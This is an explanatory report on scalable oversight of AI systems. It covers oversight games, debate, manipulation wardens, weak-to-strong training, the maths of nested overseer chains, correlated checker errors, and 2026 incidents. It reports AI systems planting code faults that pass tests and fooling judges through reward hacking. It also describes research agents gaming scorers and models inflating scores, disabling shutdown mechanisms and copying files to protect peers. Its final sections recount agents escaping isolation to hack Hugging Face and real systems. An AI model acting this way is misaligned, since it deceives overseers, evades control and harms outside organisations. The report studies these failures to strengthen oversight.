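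| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Add a fault that passes the program's tests | Both sides improved, attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Escape | Overseers improved, attackers stayed about level |

In Mafia, five overseers talk and vote together against one opponent, so the game is an odd stand-in for a lone reviewer. Still, the results suggest that a more capable model may improve more at detecting lies than at telling them.

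In the debate game, Engels and colleagues counted both debaters as attackers, although one always argued for the correct answer. A more capable pair therefore argues better for both answers, so it makes sense that the judge's task gets no harder. The judges' improvement appeared on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth neither side's skill changed much. Each set had only 20 questions.

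The escape game depends heavily on its narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each simulated month, the AI and its monitor each send the narrator five planned actions, and the narrator writes what happens. After five months, it decides whether the AI escaped. More capable attackers did hardly any better, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator may also have failed to reward cleverer plans, because it kept returning to the same ideas. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chat website, appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

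The code game is the closest to the payment-system engineer's work. The attacker took a working solution to a programming problem and added a fault. The changed program had to pass the original tests, which the attacker couldn't see, but give a wrong output for one input the attacker chose. The attacker had up to five tries. The overseer then examined the program five times, and the majority verdict counted.

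Attackers found this difficult, and even the best of them won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. But their skill rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' skill rose only slightly. The reason becomes clearer when we split the attacker's success in two:

attacker's success = chance of producing a working fault × chance that the overseer misses it

More capable models were better at producing faults that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer. An attacker can therefore succeed more often without hiding its faults any better. For example, if the share of attempts that produce a working fault rises from 20% to 60%, and the overseer misses half of the working faults in both cases, the attacker's success rate rises from 10% to 30%.

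So the code game doesn't show that attackers get better at hiding faults faster than overseers get better at finding them, but it doesn't rule that out for later models. Once an attacker can produce a working fault nearly every time, it can improve only by hiding faults better, and the study provides little evidence about attackers that capable.

### How far to trust the four games

Engels and colleagues prompted models to act as attackers. A prompted model may not use its full ability, or may refuse, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often did in the escape game. Training attackers against a particular overseer would be a harder test, but the researchers couldn't retrain many of the models because they were proprietary.

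The games were also simple. Each fault in the code game was in one short program and only had to fool automated tests and a model, so people could often spot it easily. Real attacks can spread across several files. Describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out.

Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like, rather than ability. The tested models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. Forecasts for a 400-point gap, including the success rates that Engels and colleagues calculate for chains of several overseers, extrapolate the fitted lines beyond any gap they tested. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far behind the best models of late 2026.

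The exact slopes are therefore of little use for predicting how well oversight works today. The differences between the games are more useful because they suggest that a check's design can matter as much as the size of the capability gap. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for checks that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the attacker.

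### Does debate help when the judge knows less?

Debate looked like that kind of check in the four games, and other researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may be able to question it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported some of the most encouraging early results. Two language models with the information needed to answer a question argued for different answers, and a judge without that information chose between them. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% respectively for simple baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

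These judges lacked information rather than skill. A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting its decisive sentence, but quoting a line of the new encryption routine wouldn't help an engineer who doesn't understand the mathematics.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. This form of consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, since the consultant argues for a wrong answer about half the time and nobody contradicts it. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

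### Debate with human judges

Two more recent experiments tested whether debate can change people's minds when they start with a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges (78.5% compared with 70.1%).

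Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement. In the main debate condition, they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

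The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. That final score is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started unusually low, compared with 50% to 52% in the other groups. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would have risen to about 50% on average, accounting for slightly more than half of the reported gain.

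But two more groups also judged the same statement before and after a debate, and then discussed it with other judges. After the debate but before the discussion, their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups, weighted by the sizes that the percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate therefore probably helped, by about ten percentage points, but about four in ten judgments were still wrong.

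Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate answers from these judges. When they combined several people's answers into a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss their answers added almost nothing. The second way was to rely on confident judgments. Those with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total, so a company that relied on them would still need another way to check most of the work.

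AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best across a moderate capability gap, because a judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a far less capable judge can't evaluate their arguments. But the researchers didn't vary the gap directly, and the human judges improved even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

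### When a stronger critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a version of debate in which one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem, then judges whether the answer is right. Neither the first model nor the critic has to defend an assigned position.

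The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The score combines precision and recall for both right and wrong answers. The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones only about as well as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. The size of the capability gap did not explain which pairings succeeded. In one successful pairing, the debaters could solve 62.5% of the problems and the judge 12.5%, while in one unsuccessful pairing the figures were 65% and 52%.

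With only five pairings, this explanation may not hold generally, but it suggests why a larger gap can sometimes make oversight easier. The payment-system engineer can confirm a crash by running the code, even if the critic is much better at finding the input that causes it. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique could provide most of the benefit without the extra rounds.

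These critics had no reason to mislead the judge. A system that learned to win arguments might behave very differently.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested what happens when debaters do learn to win. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task properly. The researchers trained a model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model started slightly worse than the judge at mathematics and soon overtook it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

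Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its answers, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters more because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

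Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also widened the gap by weakening the judge, switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The model fooled this judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the model's accuracy, and letting the model reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a critic. An extra round of argument can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, at least in mathematics.

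However, the critics were still dishonest. They invented quotations and made bold false claims to the weakened judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers solved this with limits of up to 150 words, which also leave less room to explain a subtle error. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the game.

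Another test started with a model instructed to give wrong answers. It soon learned in training to ignore the instructions, because correct answers won more often. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a mild test of evasion, since a bad instruction is much easier to remove than a goal the model learned in earlier training.

### A weaker warden against persuasion

An overseer can also protect a person from an AI system without judging the system's answer. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with a "warden", a second AI model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user of possible manipulation. It can't block or change messages.

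In one experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI assistant. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy, and decided how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden overseeing it was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

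The manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped most with investments, where the assistant's success rate fell by 45 percentage points. It helped least with hiring, where the rate fell by 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In hiring, the assistant could steer people while seeming only to discuss the candidates' strengths and weaknesses.

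A larger set of simulated conversations, with AI models in place of the users, tested how capable the warden had to be:

| Warden | Manipulator's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

The weakest wardens provided most of the benefit. One likely reason is that recognising pressure takes less skill than applying it, especially for an observer whom nobody is trying to persuade. Making the user more cautious may also be enough. In the simulations, instructing the user model to be skeptical worked better than some wardens but worse than several others.

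Caution has a cost when the assistant is honest. In the human experiment, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take the honest assistant's good advice. If *q* is the share of conversations that are manipulative, and a prevented manipulation is worth as much as a piece of good advice followed, the warden does more good than harm when:

35.0 × *q* > 8.6 × (1 − *q*)

That requires *q* to be above about 20%. If only one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, in 1,000 conversations the warden prevents three or four manipulations and spoils about 85 good decisions. This is the same base-rate problem as in content moderation. However, preventing a manipulation and spoiling a good decision rarely matter equally, and some of the spoiled decisions did little damage. For example, people who refused the coding agent access to a folder often offered it the specific files instead.

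The manipulator also had no chance to learn from the warden, because it couldn't read the warnings and nobody had trained it to avoid triggering them. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker overseer can catch a stronger system's ordinary attempts at manipulation, but not how long it could keep catching them if the stronger system were rewarded for evading detection.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

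In weak-to-strong training, the weaker system teaches the stronger one instead of checking each piece of its work. The weaker system labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers hope that the stronger model already has much of the ability it needs and uses the labels mainly to identify the task. If so, it may perform better than its teacher despite the errors in the labels.

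Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model after weak labels − weak teacher) / (strong model after correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the teacher's labels. With the teacher's labels, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

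Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve this kind of training, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student about 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

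One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, shows how a strong model can outperform its teacher. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and gives more weight to the strong model's own predictions where the teacher seems unreliable. It then trains the strong model on the combined labels and repeats the process.

The comparison with the human researchers isn't quite fair. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, several times as long as two people probably worked in a week. They could also submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from picking whatever happened to score well on that test. Still, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

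It is even less clear that these methods work for the models that companies sell. Anthropic tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one that had recovered 78%, so the 97% method may still be untested at that scale. The method tried on Sonnet 4 relied on the strong model's own opinions about which answer was better, and the researchers think their way of eliciting those opinions may have been too crude.

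Even recovering 100% of the gap would not show that a weak overseer can handle evasion, because a system with a hidden goal could learn the task perfectly and still behave differently when it expected nobody to check. In the experiment, the small teacher's mistakes were unintentional, no examples were chosen to exploit them, and the student had no goal of its own to protect. The researchers also had correct answers with which to measure the student, whereas an overseer facing a much more capable system may have none.

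The evasion that occurred in the experiment came from the agents doing the research. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to choose it without using the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

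The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Anthropic caught the tricks it reports and disqualified the results. People could still understand what the agents had done, and the experiment kept its important logs outside the agents' reach. Limiting submissions suppressed some of the cheating, but only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. At more practical limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

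## Can a chain of AI overseers carry human supervision further?

Nested oversight may let people supervise the most capable AI systems indirectly. People check a system that is only slightly more capable than they are. If it passes, they trust it to check a somewhat stronger system, which can then check the next. The chain can span a large capability gap even though each overseer faces only a small one.

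Researchers have proposed chains of AI overseers for years. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2018 plan called recursive reward modelling, in which models that predict human preferences help train stronger models, and the process repeats with those models. Engels and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2023 plan to build a roughly human-level AI researcher that would help evaluate and oversee more capable systems.

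A chain of AI overseers is reliable only if every approval in it is correct. Suppose the payment company's engineers approve model A, A approves B, and B approves C. If A was wrong about B, then B's approval of C is worth very little, and the engineers have no reason to suspect a problem. If each of ten approvals has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60%.

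### How many links should a chain have?

Adding links to the chain narrows the capability gap between each overseer and the system it checks, but it also adds places where oversight can fail. Engels and colleagues looked for the best number of links by treating each link as one of their oversight games, in which the difference between the two players' Elo ratings determines the overseer's odds of winning.

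In the simplest version, both slopes equal 1, so each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, for overseers and evaders alike. Let Δ be the final system's lead over the first overseer in general ability, *D* its lead at the game, and *n* the number of equal steps. Then:

chance that every link holds = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − Δ + Δ/*n*)/400))]^*n*

The term *D* − Δ is the evader's lead at the game when both sides have the same general ability. If it is negative, the overseer has the lead.

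Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, but only 400 points better at the game. An evader with the same general ability as its overseer would then be 400 points behind at the game.

| Links | Evader's lead in general ability at each link | Evader's lead at the game | Chance each link holds | Chance all links hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
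| 2 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Four links are the best choice here. Each link in a chain of eight is more reliable, but not by enough to make up for having twice as many. Even if the gap at each link were zero, a link would hold only 91% of the time.

In this example, nested oversight more than triples the chance of success, but the chain still fails two times out of three. To have a 99% chance of success across the same gap with five links, the overseer would have to beat an equally capable evader about 99.9% of the time. A chain can therefore cover a large gap reliably only if each check is already very reliable.

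### When extra links make things worse

If the game favours the evader when both sides are equally capable, the best chain has a single link. Comparing one link with two shows why. Let *a* be the evader's odds of winning at equal ability, and let *q* be the factor by which half of the total gap multiplies those odds. The chances of success are:

one link: 1 / (1 + *aq*²)

two links: 1 / (1 + *aq*)² = 1 / (1 + 2*aq* + *a*²*q*²)

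When *a* is 1 or more, *a*²*q*² is at least as large as *aq*², so the extra 2*aq* makes two links worse than one. The same argument works for longer chains. For example, if the evader has a 100-point advantage over an equally able overseer and the general gap is 400 points, a single link holds 5.3% of the time, a chain of two holds 2.3% of the time and a chain of four 0.3%. A company in that position should look for a better check instead of adding overseers.

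When *a* is less than 1, two links beat one only if *q*(1 − *a*) is greater than 2. In the 800-point example, *a* is 0.1 and *q* is 10, so splitting the gap helps a lot. With the same *a*, splitting a total gap of less than about 280 points wouldn't help.

If overseers and evaders gain skill at different rates, the advantage can shift from one side to the other along the chain. In the game about hidden faults in code, overseers started ahead but evaders improved faster. Engels and colleagues found that two links were best in this game for a middle range of ability gaps, while one link was best for smaller or larger gaps. In the other three games, overseers gained more from general ability than evaders did, and the best number of links kept rising as the gap grew.

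They then extrapolated their results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed in each game if the final system were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults in code and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The debate estimate is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would achieve by picking a side at random.

 Success also means something different in each game, from catching one planted fault to containing an AI for five simulated months.

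### How repeated risk adds up

A company would have to get through this again with each new generation of models. If each round has a chance *p* of a failure that permanently ends human control, Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control after *k* rounds as:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If each round has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that no round has failed falls to 50% after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) rounds. With a 1% chance of failure per round, that takes about 69 rounds, or nearly six years at one round a month. With a 10% chance it takes about seven rounds, and with 0.1% about 693. A company can therefore reduce the risk over a given period by making each round safer or holding fewer rounds.

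Engels and colleagues call *p* the "Compton constant" when it is the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. The physicist Arthur Compton supposedly accepted the first nuclear test because the estimated chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000. If each round carried a risk of three in 100,000, it would take about 23,000 rounds to reach even odds of losing control.

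The formula assumes that every round has the same, independent chance of failure, *p*. But a 1% estimate of *p* might instead mean that the method has a 99% chance of always working and a 1% chance of never working, in which case the chance of staying in control would still be 99% after 69 rounds. The formula can also be too optimistic, because *p* will rise if the capability gap grows from one round to the next.

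### Do AI checkers miss the same things?

Multiplying the links' chances of holding assumes that they fail independently. Shared failures can make the whole chain more likely to hold. Two links that each hold 90% of the time both hold 81% of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 90% of the time if they fail on the same occasions. Shared failures do more harm when a company puts several checkers on the same link, because each checker is meant to catch what the others miss.

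Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. If the first checker makes every mistake that the second one makes, both accept 5%, and the first adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

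Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% of false claims would get past both checkers in the example. The weaker checker would then catch about half of the stronger one's mistakes, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

Using models from different families, the obvious remedy, barely helped when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checkers' accuracy mattered more than their family. All the models judged the same fixed claims, and the researchers think errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

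Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about this many independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation on the main test was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

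"Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of the 100 people who labelled each item, and some items were ambiguous. Still, Kohli found a similar lack of independence on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. The equivalent figure for human annotators on the language tests was between four and six votes, so adding people to a panel may add independent judgement that another model doesn't.

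The overlap may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favoured models resembling themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

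Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 questions, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research, so part of the gap may be due to different questions.

A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each checker separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses checkers that consistently accept "larger" and reject "smaller", so checkers that rarely contradict themselves can look safer than they are.

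In a nested chain, errors can also pass from one generation to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that failures may persist in successor systems if attempts to correct them don't work, and recommends independent review. A model trained on its overseer's labels provides little independent evidence that those labels were right.

### Can people trust the overseers?

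Nested oversight assumes that each overseer honestly tries to do its job. Nobody has yet verified that the AI systems now overseeing other AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what their developers intend. AI companies increasingly use such systems internally, including for safety evaluations, which makes it harder for staff to understand how their oversight works.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect another AI system from shutdown. In one scenario, a model had to score 20 of another agent's outputs, which the researchers had designed to fail, and the company would retire the agent if its score was too low. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, but across the scenarios all eight did so in some way, such as inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the agent's files to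 another server.

In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other agent. Some models also graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated scores when they didn't. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn the team doesn't know why the models behave this way.

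A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Models protected the employee about as much as the agent, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be specific to other AI systems.

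These experiments also don't show collusion, which would require both sides to cooperate. For example, a coding agent might leave a signal in its work that the reviewer recognised as a request for approval. The agent under review did nothing to help in these experiments, but a reviewer that inflates scores by itself does much the same damage.

A company could reduce the temptation by not telling the reviewer whose work it is checking, how well the two have worked together before, or what will happen after a low score. This would be harder in a long-running chain, where a capable overseer might work out the consequences of a low score for itself.

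### Does a more capable model make a better checker?

The calculations also assume that skill at checking follows general ability. But the way work is presented can make the same model a worse checker. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models identical actions, either as something they had just done or as something a user had sent them. The models missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared to be their own. Telling a model that it had written the work did not have this effect by itself.

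A company can reduce this bias by sending each piece of work to the reviewer in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples, which can make the monitors look more reliable than they are at checking their own actions.

An overseer's access to information also matters. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour through a separate "observer" role, rewarding answers that match what it did. The observer did much better than outside models trained on the same data because it had access to the model's internal activity.

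This suggests that an overseer doesn't always need greater general ability to check a stronger system. But the observer is part of the model it observes, so people have to trust the model's reports about itself. An outside overseer is less likely to share the model's goals but sees less of what the model is doing.

### What automated code review can catch

Despite these problems, a single AI overseer can already be useful. Anthropic used its automated Claude reviewer to look back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs before they reached users.

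Those bugs had already got past the company's existing checks, so catching them is an improvement. If the existing checks stop 80% of serious bugs and automated review catches a third of the rest, the share that escapes falls from 20% to about 13%. The automated reviewer doesn't have to be better than an engineer, as long as it catches some bugs that engineers miss.

However, Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and a test on past incidents can't show how engineers would have responded to its comments. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. A Claude reviewer may be worse at finding Claude's mistakes, given what Goel and colleagues found about similar models. The company could test this by planting faults in code written by engineers and code written by Claude, then comparing how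 many the reviewer catches in each.

The result also says little about evasion, since nobody wrote those bugs to get past a Claude reviewer.

### How cautious should an overseer be?

Any overseer has to balance missing faults against blocking useful work. A company can adjust the overseer's level of caution according to how often things go wrong, rather than keep it fixed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for doing this.

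The AI agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing, and scores how useful each would be. A group of weaker overseers then scores the same actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the safe default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of:

usefulness − *λ* × penalty

The number *λ* sets the level of caution. After each action, the system learns whether it caused harm and updates the number:

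new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and *η* controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and *η* at 0.3, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285, while each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below about one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that this works even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as enough caution always leads to the safe default.

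The test used 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches. There was a 50% chance that the agent was secretly instructed to add a security hole to the most thorough patch. The quickest patch never contained a deliberate hole and served as the safe default. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

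| Method | Patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the quickest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its targets fairly closely, but it gave up many of the useful patches to do so. The overseers also seem to have added little. A company could ignore them and use the most thorough patch for about 9% of the problems, chosen at random, and the quickest patch for the rest. By the figures in the table, that would also give about 5% bad patches and solve about 13.5% of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than with the overseers.

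The random method works only if the company already knows how often the thorough patches are bad. The calibrated method can adapt when that rate changes. It stayed within about two percentage points of its target in a test where the share of agents with secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through.

Caution can also reduce performance much less than it did here. In one text-based game with moral choices, a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's score.

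The main difficulty outside an experiment is finding out which actions caused harm. The method can cope with delays and random errors in the feedback, but not with harm that consistently goes unnoticed. If the payment company discovers only half of the bad changes, a 5% target allows an actual rate of about 10%. An agent that hides its faults well would make the system less cautious, because each undetected fault counts as a success.

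Overman and Bayati also say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls an average and becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. The payment company could use it to limit display errors on its website, but not to prevent leaks of card numbers.

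## Did AI systems in 2026 slip past supervision through volume or through evasion?

In most of the incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents got past supervision because nobody was watching, staff didn't act on a warning, or someone had left a limit open. The misbehaviour was often easy to recognise once somebody looked. Some agents did try to hide what they had done, but usually from automated graders or strangers rather than from the people responsible for them. Evasion that worked would not be on record, so it may have been more common than these incidents suggest.

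The best-documented cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal software store, where they posted more than 70,000 messages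 and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

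OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach, which lasted from 11 to 13 July:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an early message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
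| 5 July | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the system offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents posted their first message on 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, as one of the main findings, that OpenAI did not know of its own role.

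Only the last warning came too late. On 27 June the tool worked, and the people who investigated correctly concluded that agents were using a message board nobody had given them, but they let the run continue. Even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp what the message board meant. People failed to act on something they could understand, so neither the volume gap nor the capability gap fully explains what happened.

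OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents were very open in their reasoning. But the company made this estimate after it already understood the incident, and a page only helps if somebody acts on it. A new rule for serious alerts may matter more. Staff who receive one are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. The rule will be hard to keep if most alerts turn out to be false, because each unnecessary pause wastes research time.

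### Incidents found months later

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by going back through old records. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

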